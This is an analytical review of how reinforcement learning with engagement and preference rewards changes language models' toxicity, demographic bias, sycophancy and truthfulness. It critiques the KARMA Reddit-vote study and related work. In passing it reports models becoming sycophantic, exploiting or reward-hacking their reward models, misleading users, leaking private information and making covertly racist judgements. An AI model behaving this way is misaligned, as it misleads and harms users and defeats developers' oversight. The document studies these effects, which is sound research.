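LCO has a further advantage in this test because Perspective, which measures the results, also scores the candidate tweets. After listing its rules, the model writes five versions, combines some of the less toxic ones and rewrites some of the more toxic ones. GPT-4o makes the final choice. The improvement could therefore partly reflect avoidance of whatever Perspective detects. Wan and colleagues also tested the two halves of the method separately. On GPT-4, listing the rules alone brought the growth rate down to 41.7%, while searching for better versions without the rules left it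 at 60.5%. Most of the benefit thus seems to come from telling the model what to avoid.

In these experiments GPT-3.5 judged which tweets were engaging, and no real users saw them. The results show that language models make posts more toxic when the goal is engagement, but not that the toxic posts would have attracted more people. Tweets are also written for an audience, so the same model might behave differently when the goal is to keep one person talking.

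Training a model on an audience's choices can also make it more combative. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two models with 8 billion parameters write pairs of election campaign messages, then fine-tuned each model on the messages that simulated voters preferred. The share of messages with populist rhetoric, such as attacks on "the radical progressive left", rose from 26.7% to 30.0% for Qwen3 and from 23.0% to 24.5% for Llama 3.1. They used rejection fine-tuning with two candidate messages, a mild form of optimisation. *KARMA*, which uses PPO and a reward learned from Reddit votes, is closer to the kind of training that could amplify this tendency.

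### Using PPO to reduce toxicity

PPO does not inherently make a model ruder. Li and colleagues found that toxicity barely changed after training on general human preferences, and PPO can sharply reduce toxicity when the reward penalises it. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to continue sentences from RealToxicityPrompts. A toxicity classifier rewarded harmless continuations and penalised toxic ones, and training included a KL penalty.

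The trained model then wrote 20 continuations for each of 4,000 new prompts, half of them toxic, and Perspective scored the results. On toxic prompts, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.642 to 0.174, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 70% to 4%. On non-toxic prompts, that share fell from 23% to 0.5%. The classifier used for the reward and Perspective were both trained on comments collected by Jigsaw, so they may miss some of the same toxic content.

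Results on larger models have been less consistent. *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, a Hugging Face tutorial, describes a similar experiment with a hate-speech classifier as the reward. PPO halved the average toxicity score of GPT-Neo 2.7B, from 0.188 to 0.092. For GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model that Chai Research also used, the score fell only from 0.170 to 0.151. With 400 responses per model and widely varying scores, that difference is too small to distinguish from zero. Hugging Face reports that the larger models were harder to train and could collapse if the learning rate was too high. The tutorial used only training prompts with toxicity scores above 0.3, so that the models would produce enough toxic text for PPO to discourage.

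### The cost to minority groups

A developer who worries that an engagement reward will make a chatbot ruder could add a penalty for toxicity. Two studies from 2021 showed that efforts to reduce toxicity can harm the groups they are partly meant to protect. Both predate the common use of PPO for chatbots and tested methods other than a reward penalty, such as filtering the training data, discarding toxic outputs, or steering the model away from toxic words as it writes.

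Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 and measured its perplexity on harmless tweets. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a higher value means that the model predicts the text less well. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets containing minority identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim". Stronger interventions did more damage. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high under the strongest setting of another method. Crowdworkers also found that the detoxified models were more likely to change the subject when continuing a prompt in African-American English.

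The cause was the data used to train the toxicity classifiers. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mislabelled it as toxic, and many toxic comments do attack minorities. The classifiers therefore learned to treat both the dialect and the names of minority groups as signs of toxicity. PPO would repeat the error by penalising harmless replies in the dialect, making them rarer.

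Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found that filtering toxic documents out of the training data made a model with 1.4 billion parameters worse at predicting text about female actors. The original model had predicted text about male and female actors equally well. Among the ethnic groups tested, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans.

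The study also found that after strong detoxification, further reductions in toxicity scores can become meaningless. Human raters judged most of the continuations with very high scores to be harmless. With the strictest filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the average score further would mostly have taught the model to avoid such words.

Faal and colleagues knew of both studies and tried to avoid the problem by training their reward classifier to recognise which gender, religion, race or sexual orientation a comment mentioned, as well as whether it was toxic. This was meant to make the classifier less likely to confuse the two. After PPO, toxicity was lower on prompts about every gender, racial and religious group they tested. However, a model can also achieve a low toxicity score by writing vaguely about a group or changing the subject.

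Measures based on probability can miss this kind of avoidance. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it raises the average loss per token on a text of n tokens by at most −(log ε)/n. If a filter rejects 99% of 100-token responses that mention Muslims, the loss on those responses rises by at most 0.046 per token, which would be easy to overlook even though the chatbot has almost stopped mentioning Muslims. Best-of-N with a toxicity penalty can hide the same problem, so developers also need to count how often the chatbot discusses each group and have people read its responses.

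## PPO against a reward learned from Reddit votes

Few researchers have used PPO to train language models on a learned engagement reward and then tested them for both toxicity and demographic bias. Scott and Roberts (2026) did so in *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Language Models with Social Feedback*, using a reward learned from Reddit votes. Their abstract mentions shifts in toxicity and bias but not their direction. *KARMA*, a companion study from May 2026, gives figures for six models. It also applies the same reward to two kinds of prompt, which helps to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the training text.

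### From votes to a reward

A Reddit comment's score is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes. The raw score makes a poor label because a dull reply in a popular thread can score higher than a good one in a quiet thread. The KARMA team therefore counted a comment as successful if its score reached 40% of the score of its parent, the comment it answers.

The researchers fitted a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters to 400,000 of these labelled comments. Reddit's voters belong to some 14,000 communities with very different norms, so the researchers removed the community names and put the conversations into a chat format, hoping the model would learn what makes a reply work in general. The model predicted the label correctly 70.8% of the time. This is not directly comparable with the 69% that Li and colleagues' reward model achieved, because their model had to choose between two answers to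 the same prompt, while a model that judges single comments can gain accuracy just by recognising the kinds of thread in which replies do well.

The team then used PPO to train LLaMA-8B, two Falcon models (1 billion and 7 billion parameters) and three Pythia models (70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion). Each run used about 100,000 examples and a KL penalty with β = 0.5. *Pythia* (2023) introduced the Pythia models to help researchers study how language models change during pretraining. All six models are small by 2026 standards and had only been pretrained, so they were much less like a finished chatbot than the models companies normally train with PPO.

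### The same reward on two kinds of prompt

The KARMA-Benign models responded to prompts from ordinary chat data during training, while the KARMA-Toxic models responded to Reddit threads. PPO reinforces only responses that the model itself writes, so even KARMA-Toxic did not learn by imitating Reddit comments. But a hostile thread is likely to draw hostile responses from the model, which PPO can then reinforce.

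If toxicity rises after training on Reddit threads but falls after training on chat prompts, the threads are the likely cause. Both versions had the same reward model, so a general preference for rudeness in the reward could not explain the result. If a change appears in both versions, the reward is a more likely cause.

The separation is incomplete, though, because the two conditions differ in how well the reward works as well as in the text. The reward model learned from Reddit, so it is probably more accurate on Reddit threads than on chat prompts. For a request unlike its training data, such as one for a packing list, it may rank the responses by some irrelevant feature or give them all about the same score.

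### Toxicity fell on chat prompts and split on Reddit threads

The table shows toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, where lower is better.

| Model | Before PPO | PPO on chat prompts (change) | PPO on Reddit threads (change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | 0.058 | 0.041 (−0.017) | 0.070 (+0.012) |
| Falcon-7B | 0.068 | 0.038 (−0.030) | 0.078 (+0.010) |
| LLaMA-8B | 0.069 | 0.070 (+0.001) | 0.093 (+0.024) |
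| Pythia-70M | 0.095 | 0.061 (−0.034) | 0.028 (−0.067) |
| Pythia-1B | 0.071 | 0.053 (−0.018) | 0.037 (−0.034) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.078 | 0.039 (−0.039) | 0.057 (−0.021) |

Training on chat prompts made five of the six models less toxic and left LLaMA-8B almost unchanged. Training on Reddit threads made the Falcon and LLaMA models more toxic and all three Pythia models less toxic. Average toxicity across the six models fell from 0.073 to 0.050 with chat prompts and to 0.061 with Reddit threads.

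The KARMA team concludes that Reddit text can introduce toxicity and that developers can largely avoid this by applying the reward to harmless prompts. The comparison between the two trained versions gives this some support, since the Reddit version was more toxic in four of the six models. The exceptions were the two smallest Pythia models. There is no sign that a reward learned from Reddit votes favours toxic language, at least on ordinary prompts. Voters may dislike rudeness, or PPO may have made the models blander for reasons unrelated to the votes.

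KARMA reports that the fall on chat prompts was significant at p < 0.01, using what it calls a paired Wilcoxon rank sum test. That name mixes up two tests, one for paired data and one for unpaired. With a single average for each model, the figures in the table give one-sided p-values of 0.031 for the paired test and 0.013 for the unpaired one, so neither reaches the reported level. The researchers also scored separate types of toxicity, such as threats and insults, so they probably pooled these scores across models. Scores for the same texts are not independent, so pooling them makes a result look more certain than it is.

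LLaMA-8B also behaved differently from the other models on sentiment and sycophancy. The team suspects it matters that the reward model is also a LLaMA model, since a model from the same family might exploit it more easily. They left LLaMA-1B out of the experiments for this reason. But with only one LLaMA model in the study, the results can't show whether the difference comes from the model family or from LLaMA-8B itself. A family effect also would not explain the rise in toxicity on Reddit threads, since both Falcon models became more toxic too.

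### How far the penalty let the models move

The KL penalty in this study was strong. If β = 0.5 and the reward r lies between 0 and 1, the optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(2r) before rescaling. Training all the way to the optimum would therefore change the odds between any two responses by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4.

Most gaps will be much smaller. If 7% of the responses to a prompt are toxic, a gap of 0.1 in their favour raises their share only to 8.4%, and the same gap against them reduces it to 5.8%.

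The KL penalty also limits the total change in the policy. The best policy cannot do worse on the training objective than the starting policy, so the gain in average reward must be at least β times the KL divergence. A gain of 0.1 therefore allows a divergence of at most 0.2, about as much as best-of-two sampling produces (log 2 − ½ ≈ 0.19). One would expect side effects of a few hundredths from such mild optimisation, so they offer little reassurance about a company that trains a chatbot with the same reward and a much weaker penalty.

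The intended benefits were mostly small too. On a test of telling jokes from other text, where guessing would score about 50%, the models scored 48.9% to 51.2% before PPO and 50.0% to 53.5% after it. Training on chat prompts improved sentiment classification in five models, with the largest gain in Pythia-1B, from 37.6% to 42.9%. Training on Reddit threads improved it only in Falcon-1B. Both tests measure how well a model classifies text, so they don't show whether its replies became funnier or more engaging.

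A few of the side effects look too large for this penalty. If the toxicity score is treated as the share of toxic responses, the fall from 0.095 to 0.028 in Pythia-70M cuts the odds of a toxic response by a factor of 3.6. At the optimum, this would require toxic responses to get a reward about 0.65 lower than the rest, a wide gap for a reward model that is right only 71% of the time. This could still happen, because the limit applies strictly only to the training prompts and a PPO run can overshoot the optimum. But a tiny model that had started to repeat itself or write nonsense would also get a low toxicity score.

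### Did the reward reduce stereotyping?

The KARMA team treats a lower CrowS-Pairs score as better, and concludes that the reward reduced stereotyping.

| Model | Before PPO | PPO on chat prompts (change) | PPO on Reddit threads (change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | −0.133 | −0.239 (−0.106) | −0.203 (−0.070) |
| Falcon-7B | −0.123 | −0.268 (−0.145) | −0.221 (−0.098) |
| LLaMA-8B | 0.023 | −0.026 (−0.049) | −0.101 (−0.124) |
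| Pythia-70M | −0.192 | −2.070 (−1.878) | −0.321 (−0.129) |
| Pythia-1B | −0.200 | −0.431 (−0.231) | −0.321 (−0.121) |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.207 | −0.240 (−0.033) | −0.205 (+0.002) |

The ideal CrowS-Pairs score, however, is neutral rather than low, as *MASCRDM* (2026) also stresses. KARMA gives no formula for its score, but its numbers resemble those from a measure in *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024), which subtracts the log-probability of the less stereotyped sentence in a pair from that of the more stereotyped one, so zero is neutral. On this scale, 11 of the 12 trained versions ended up further from neutral than they began. The exception, Pythia-6.9B on Reddit threads, moved 0.002 closer to zero.

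The sign may also be wrong. If KARMA subtracts in that order, five of the six models already preferred counter-stereotyped sentences before PPO. *BTLM-3B-8K* (2023) found the opposite in similar models, with Falcon-7B preferring the stereotyped sentence in 67.8% of pairs and LLaMA-2-7B in 66.9%. The comparison is imperfect because KARMA's Falcon models are probably from a later generation. Its Falcon-7B answered 65.3% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, while the original Falcon-7B got 26.2%. Its Falcon-1B scored 39.3%, close to the 42.5% that TII's *Falcon3 1B Base* (2024) lists for that newer model.

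*Pythia* reports that larger Pythia models showed more gender stereotyping on a revised CrowS-Pairs. In KARMA, the larger Pythia models start with slightly lower scores. This is only a hint that lower scores mean more stereotyping, because the differences are tiny and KARMA's scores cover more than gender.

KARMA may subtract the probabilities in the opposite order, which would explain all of this. A negative score would then mean a preference for stereotypes, and Pythia-70M's fall from −0.192 to −2.070 would be a large increase in bias. The sign may not be reversed, however, because extreme exceptions could make the average negative even if most pairs favour the stereotype. With either sign, the scores do not show that the models became fairer.

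A model can also get a low score because it is bad at language. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tested Pythia-1B from the start of pretraining. With random weights, the model preferred the stereotyped sentence in 43.6% of pairs, which seems to show a mild preference against stereotypes. The figure fell to 38.7% after 32 training steps and was back at 44.6% after 512. On pairs about race, it fell from 43.9% to 26.2% by step 64 before recovering. A model at that stage has learned almost nothing about the world and spreads its probability fairly evenly over tokens, so the sentence that splits into more tokens probably tends to get a lower probability, whatever it means.

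If PPO damaged a model's ability to model language, its bias score could therefore change without any change in its underlying bias. This is most likely for Pythia-70M, whose score moved eight times as far as any other model's. If the score is an average log-ratio, it changed by 1.88, and the optimum allows a change of at most 2 for any pair of responses. To produce that change at the optimum, the reward model would have had to score one sentence in almost every pair close to 1 and the other close to 0, even though the two often differ by a single word.

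### Racial and socioeconomic bias

Most categories of bias shifted in the direction that KARMA counts as improvement when the models were trained on chat prompts. The results for race and socioeconomic status were less stable. Training on chat prompts reduced measured socioeconomic bias significantly more than training on Reddit threads, but racial bias remained in both versions. The team infers that the socioeconomic bias comes largely from Reddit text, and that the racial bias comes from the reward model and could pass to other models trained with it.

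The comparison between prompts, which was designed for questions like this, supports the point about socioeconomic bias fairly well, provided that the score measures what the KARMA team assumes. The inference about race is weaker, because the two versions share PPO as well as the reward model. A biased reward model is plausible, since *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. The KARMA team could check this by comparing the reward model's scores for pairs of replies that differ only in the racial group they mention.

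### Sycophancy, truthfulness and knowledge

The researchers also tested sycophancy, truthfulness (with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions) and general knowledge (with MMLU). Each table cell lists the scores before PPO, after PPO on chat prompts and after PPO on Reddit threads, in that order. Lower scores are better for sycophancy, and higher scores are better for the other two.

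| Model | Sycophancy | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | 0.482 / 0.383 / 0.182 | −23.3 / −34.6 / −31.1 | 0.393 / 0.391 / 0.369 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.470 / 0.355 / 0.210 | −21.6 / −35.1 / −38.4 | 0.653 / 0.643 / 0.623 |
| LLaMA-8B | 0.998 / 1.011 / 1.103 | −23.0 / −36.2 / −31.0 | 0.541 / 0.537 / 0.532 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.001 / −0.011 / 0.003 | −17.5 / −19.4 / −5.4 | 0.198 / 0.192 / 0.195 |
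| Pythia-1B | −0.002 / −0.012 / 0.003 | −23.2 / −37.4 / −5.4 | 0.233 / 0.229 / 0.229 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.003 / −0.010 / 0.002 | −26.8 / −34.9 / −21.0 | 0.248 / 0.241 / 0.243 |

The sycophancy scores go above 1 and below 0, so they cannot be the share of responses in which a model agreed with the user. The Pythia models score almost zero throughout, perhaps because such weak models barely react to a user's stated opinion. Both Falcon models became less sycophantic, and the drop was bigger on Reddit threads than on chat prompts, the reverse of what happened with toxicity. KARMA concludes that training on chat prompts reliably reduced sycophancy, among other behaviours, but the reduction in sycophancy was not statistically significant in its own test.

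The abstract's claim that factuality fell in all conditions is stronger than the truthfulness results support. The team takes the reported fall as evidence that Reddit votes themselves reward misconceptions. Truthfulness fell in all six models after training on chat prompts, but after training on Reddit threads it fell in the Falcon and LLaMA models and rose in all three Pythia models. The scores of Pythia-70M and Pythia-1B started almost six points apart and finished at −5.435 and −5.436. Such close scores are unlikely for models of such different sizes. Both models may have ended up giving similar empty or repetitive answers, or there may be an error in the scoring.

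The team also considered whether the models became less truthful because PPO made them forget what they had learned in pretraining. They expected forgetting to lower MMLU scores as well. MMLU fell in all 12 comparisons but only slightly, so they judged forgetting unlikely. However, MMLU could not show whether the Pythia models had forgotten anything, because none of them scored above 25% even before PPO, and guessing would score that much on four-option questions. The Falcon models did score above 25% before PPO, and they lost 2.4 and 3.0 percentage points after PPO on Reddit threads. On the full test of about 14,000 questions, those losses would be well outside sampling error.

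The lower truthfulness scores after training on chat prompts are the most consistent unwanted change in the study. Rewarding popularity could easily have this effect, since a confidently stated myth may get more votes than a careful correction. But KARMA's scale for TruthfulQA isn't the usual percentage of correct answers, and if the score depends on how an answer is worded, it could have fallen because the models' style changed.

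### A better predictor of votes and a worse reward

The team also built a reward model that took the name of the subreddit (the Reddit community) and the date and time of posting as input, along with the conversation. It predicted votes more accurately than the original, by about 3–4%, and scored a random successful comment above a random unsuccessful one 77.2% of the time. The researchers used it to train two models.

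| Measure | Falcon-1B: before / original reward / with metadata | Pythia-1B: before / original reward / with metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising humour | 0.498 / 0.514 / 0.491 | 0.500 / 0.501 / 0.499 |
| CrowS-Pairs | −0.133 / −0.239 / −0.226 | −0.200 / −0.431 / −0.300 |
| Toxicity | 0.058 / 0.041 / 0.100 | 0.071 / 0.053 / −0.018 |
| Sycophancy | 0.482 / 0.383 / 0.593 | −0.002 / −0.012 / −0.015 |

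With the extra information in the reward, Falcon-1B's toxicity rose by 72%, from 0.058 to 0.100, the largest rise in the study. It also became more sycophantic and slightly worse at recognising humour. The team attributes this to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an easy clue instead of the quality it was supposed to learn. The subreddit and the hour help to predict votes but are weak evidence of whether a reply is good.

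The way PPO uses a reward makes this explanation plausible. All the candidate responses to a prompt share the same subreddit and posting time. If replies in one forum tend to do well, the reward model can become more accurate by scoring all of them higher, but this does not help PPO choose between two responses to the same thread. The reward model may also have learned less about the text, which would make the comparisons PPO depends on noisier. Ordinary chat prompts have no subreddit, so if the team used them here, the reward model was judging conversations without information it had learned to rely on.

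This is a useful warning against choosing a reward model by how well it predicts engagement, but the evidence comes almost entirely from Falcon-1B. Pythia-1B's results were mixed, and one of them, a toxicity of −0.018, is impossible because toxicity can't be negative. That number is exactly the model's toxicity after PPO with the original reward (0.053) minus its toxicity before PPO (0.071), so someone may have entered a difference in place of a score.

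### The missing neutral reward

KARMA has no control group trained with PPO on an uninformative reward, and reinforcement learning can change a model even when the rewards are random. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of the same model on identical responses with identical random rewards, and one improved more than the other. The Falcon and Pythia models might likewise have changed in different directions on Reddit threads partly because they already differed before PPO, regardless of what the reward model learned from the votes.

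*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) uses a suitable control, called yoking. One copy of a model receives rewards that depend on its answers, and a second copy receives the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answers. In a repeat of KARMA, a yoked copy of Falcon-1B would see the same prompts and receive the same mixture of high and low scores, but writing what Reddit users like would not raise its scores. If its toxicity also fell from 0.058 to 0.041, the votes would not be needed to explain the fall.

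A full experiment would train a yoked copy on each kind of prompt. Suppose the yoked copies of Falcon-1B ended with a toxicity of 0.050 on chat prompts and 0.065 on Reddit threads. The actual results were 0.041 and 0.070, so the reward would have lowered toxicity by 0.009 on chat prompts and raised it by 0.005 on Reddit threads. The 0.015 difference between the yoked copies would be the effect of the text without a meaningful reward.

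No independent replication of KARMA seems to have appeared by December 2026. Coding errors can create the appearance of side effects in this kind of research. The LessWrong post *do language models really learn to mislead humans via rlhf* re-examined a well-known study which reported that RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It argues that major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and prone to reward hacking, may explain much of the result. KARMA's negative toxicity score and nearly identical TruthfulQA scores are good reasons for a similar check. Retraining the two smallest Pythia models would take little compute, and reading a few dozen of their responses would show whether they can still write a coherent sentence.

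## Demographic bias after reinforcement learning

Training can make a chatbot more likely to agree with stereotypes, to associate a group with bad traits without saying so openly, or to give some users worse answers. These changes need to be measured separately, because the same training can reduce one and increase another. Most of the experiments rewarded general helpfulness rather than engagement, so they show how a reward can affect bias but not what an engagement reward would do.

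### Early findings at the laboratories

The first laboratories to use RLHF on chatbots found that it did not remove bias. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but no less biased on two standard tests, including CrowS-Pairs. According to Li and colleagues, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic noticed undesired behaviour the same year, when they released a widely used preference dataset. Perez and colleagues, among others, then found that models trained with RLHF, especially larger ones, tended to express stronger political views and racial biases.

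According to a student report by Zalouk and Chen, *Measuring and Reducing Bias in LLMs introduced by Reinforcement Learning*, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind also found social biases in all their baseline models for the chatbot Sparrow, and stronger ones after RLHF. They thought this might be because RLHF made the chatbot less likely to abstain from answering, which by itself can worsen a bias score.

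### Four models tested at every stage

Li and colleagues tested three Pythia models (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and Llama-7B before training, after SFT and after PPO or DPO. The training data contained about 100,000 prompts from Anthropic's collection, each with a chosen and a rejected response. After SFT on the chosen responses, the team trained one copy of each model with PPO and another with DPO.

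| What the test measured | Result after PPO or DPO | Stage that contributed most |
|---|---|---|
| Highest toxicity among five continuations of a sentence | No clear change | Slight rise in SFT, slight fall afterwards |
| Agreement with 1,152 stereotyped statements | Rose from under 0.4 to over 0.8 | SFT |
| Failure to recognise 983 immoral actions as wrong | Fell from 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | SFT, with further gains from PPO and DPO |
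| Accuracy on 817 questions that invite misconceptions | Fell by 25% on average | SFT |
| Disclosure of private information in 1,800 prompts | Rose by 12% on average | PPO and DPO |

The averages were the same in the version Li and colleagues published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. The pattern also held when the system prompt told the models that they did not have to follow human morals.

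Most of the rise in stereotype agreement had therefore happened before the models were trained with PPO or DPO. Annotators had also chosen responses for being helpful and harmless, not for keeping users talking. The study is good evidence that training on ordinary preference data can greatly increase stereotype agreement, but weak evidence that reinforcement learning or optimising for engagement does so. The loss of privacy is easier to attribute to PPO or DPO. Li and colleagues suggest that training on comparisons favouring helpful answers made the models comply with the latest request, even when an earlier instruction told them to keep the information private.

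The toxicity results show why imitation and comparison can have different effects. Of the chosen responses, 5.7% had a toxicity score above 0.5, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. SFT trains a model to imitate the chosen responses, including the toxic ones, whereas PPO and DPO train it on the difference between the two sets, which favours less toxic language. In these models the two effects roughly cancelled out.

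The size of the rise in stereotype agreement is harder to interpret. The test recorded only each model's most confident answer, so a small change in probability could flip many answers from no to yes. If the log-odds of "yes" followed a bell curve across the statements, with a standard deviation of 0.3, raising the probability of "yes" on a typical statement from 48% to 56% would move the score from 0.4 to 0.8. The average probability of "yes" would show how much the models' answers had changed.

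### Prejudice or agreeableness?

Li and colleagues suggest that the models learned from the helpfulness data to agree with what users say, and that this sycophancy extended to stereotypes. This explanation is plausible because an analysis by Sharma and colleagues, described in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views.

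The results fit this explanation only loosely. The prompt introduced each stereotype with "Here's a statement", not as the user's opinion, so agreement with users would have had to spread to statements in general. A general tendency to answer "yes" would explain both the stereotype scores and the better moral scores, but "yes" answers rose by only 18.5 percentage points on the moral test after PPO, compared with more than 40 on the stereotype test. This could be because the models became especially willing to endorse statements, because they became more prejudiced, or because their answers on the stereotype test were closer to switching from "no" to "yes".

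*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models in English, German and Polish and found that they tended to answer "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. Saying yes is therefore not a general tendency of language models, although training on Anthropic's data could still have produced it in these four models.

Researchers could separate agreeableness from prejudice by also asking the model whether it agrees with the opposite of each stereotype. An agreeable model would endorse both "women are bad at driving" and "women are good at driving", while a prejudiced one would endorse only the first. The table gives invented results for a model that agrees with 85% of stereotypes after training.

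| Model | Agrees with the stereotype | Agrees with its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35% | 65% |
| After training, if it became agreeable | 85% | 95% |
| After training, if it became prejudiced | 85% | 15% |

The original test would give the same score to both trained models, the agreeable one and the prejudiced one. Researchers can measure prejudice by taking the log-odds that a model agrees with a stereotype and subtracting the log-odds that it agrees with the opposite. The difference is about −1.2 before training and in the agreeable model, but +3.5 in the prejudiced one. Log-odds are better than percentages here because two percentages close to 100 cannot differ by much.

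Attributing the statement to the user in some prompts and to a stranger in others would also show whether the model defers to the user in particular. Repeating the statements about other groups would show whether it has become more negative about everyone.

Parts of this design already exist in research on sycophancy. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) asks models whether they agree with a stated position and varies whether the prompt calls for a casual friend, an ordinary assistant or an honest expert. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measures how much a model's agreement with a claim shifts when the prompt's wording pushes it towards or away from that claim. In the six models tested, sycophancy increased when the wording expressed more certainty. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) uses questions that assume a stereotype is true, then has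 the user try to persuade the model that the stereotype is valid.

Nobody seems to have run the full comparison on one model before and after each stage of training. It would be easy to do with the models that Li and colleagues used, because it only requires writing new statements and asking the same yes-or-no question. Training separate copies on only the helpfulness data or only the harmlessness data would test whether the helpfulness data caused the rise.

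### Overt and covert stereotypes

Newer chatbots usually reject a stereotype when asked about it directly. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3 70B with the version Meta trained as an assistant. They asked each model directly how much it agreed that black was related to bad things, such as guilt or weapons, and white to good or harmless ones. The pretrained model gave biased answers 49.6% of the time, and the assistant did so 8.1% of the time.

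Li and colleagues found the opposite in their experiments, probably in part because of the training data. They note that the developers of GPT-4 and Llama 2 used data with additional safety labels, whereas their own experiments used general preferences. The pretrained Llama 3 score does not necessarily indicate a strong bias towards stereotypes, since a model answering at random could score close to 50%.

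On indirect questions, however, the assistant showed more bias than the pretrained model. Asked to match the words "black" and "white" to items such as a revolver and a wallet, the pretrained model gave the stereotyped answer 64.1% of the time and the assistant 91.4%. An unbiased model would give it about 50% of the time. Sun and colleagues argue that the assistant does not recognise these prompts as being about race, so the safety training that suppresses racist answers has no effect.

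They found support for this in the smaller Llama 3 8B. They took the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) for "black" and "white" and inserted them into a prompt asking whether a word referred to race or colour. With activations from the indirect questions, the assistant tended to answer colour, while the pretrained model treated the two meanings about equally. Replacing the assistant's activations with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced the share of stereotyped answers from 97.3% to 71.2%.

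The assistant may have taken "black" to mean a colour rather than a race, matching it with a revolver because of the colour of guns and with guilt because darkness is a metaphor for evil. When the team replaced the colours with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the assistant gave the stereotyped answer only 38.5% of the time. The 91.4% figure is therefore good evidence that training changed the model's associations, but weaker evidence that it made the model more prejudiced against Black people. The comparison also covers everything Meta did after pretraining, so it does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

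Testing for racial bias through dialect avoids words such as "black", which can refer to either race or colour. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) put tweets in African-American English and standard American English into the prompt "a person who says [tweet] tends to be". They then measured the probability that models gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy" as the next word. No prompt mentioned race. In one set of 2,019 pairs, the two tweets had the same meaning, so only the dialect differed.

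To study the effect of human feedback, the team compared OpenAI's GPT-3, trained without it, with GPT-3.5, trained with it. They rated the models' strongest associations from −2 (least favourable) to 2 (most favourable).

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourability when the prompt names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Favourability when the prompt uses African-American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |
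| Strength of stereotypes when the prompt uses African-American English | 0.153 | 0.187 |

Only the improvement in the first row is statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues correctly say that human feedback widened the gap between overt and covert stereotypes, but this happened because the overt ones improved. The test used nine prompts per model and could not rule out a change in the strength of covert stereotypes, for which the 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.09. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may also differ in ways unrelated to human feedback.

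Larger models showed less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice. Further tests with Appalachian English and text with random errors found that a general dislike of non-standard writing could not explain the results.

The covert stereotypes affected simulated decisions. When the models judged a defendant from a single tweet, they convicted 68.7% of the time if the tweet was in African-American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African-American English and 22.8% for standard English. These averages mix models trained with and without human feedback, so they don't show whether RLHF made the decisions worse.

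Hofmann and colleagues think the overt stereotypes improved because people recognise open racism and train models to avoid it. Common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Users' reactions would not supply them either, because a user who receives a condescending answer does not know what answer someone writing in standard English would have received.

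### Group bias in reward models

A reward model can be biased even when the prompt isn't about race or gender. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) added short statements of identity to the start of candidate responses and found racial and gender bias in reward models trained on several open datasets. Adding modified examples to the training data reduced the bias. *Reward Model Perspectives* compared reward models with the opinions of different social groups and found that the models matched several groups poorly. Prompting the models to adopt a group's point of view did not solve the problem.

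Bias in a reward model does not necessarily carry over to a chatbot trained with it. In a Meta study, *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) scored identical responses under two versions of a prompt that differed only in the race or gender mentioned. Skywork, an open reward model, scored the response higher under the white version in 69.0% of race comparisons and under the male version in 73.8% of gender comparisons. The average gap was about 0.24 points for both race and gender.

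That average has no effect on GRPO training, because it raises the score of every response to a prompt equally. But the gap also depended on which prompt had produced the response. The table shows how much higher each response scored under the white or male prompt.

| Prompts compared | Response written for the white or male prompt | Response written for the Black or female prompt |
|---|---|---|
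| White and Black | +0.331 | +0.153 |
| Male and female | +0.379 | +0.088 |

Half the difference between the two columns is a bonus for matching the group in the prompt, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. Demir and colleagues used only responses with no racial or gendered words that needed swapping, so the bonus must come from something else in the content or style. The bonus can affect training because a response tailored to women may outscore a neutral one when the user says she is a woman.

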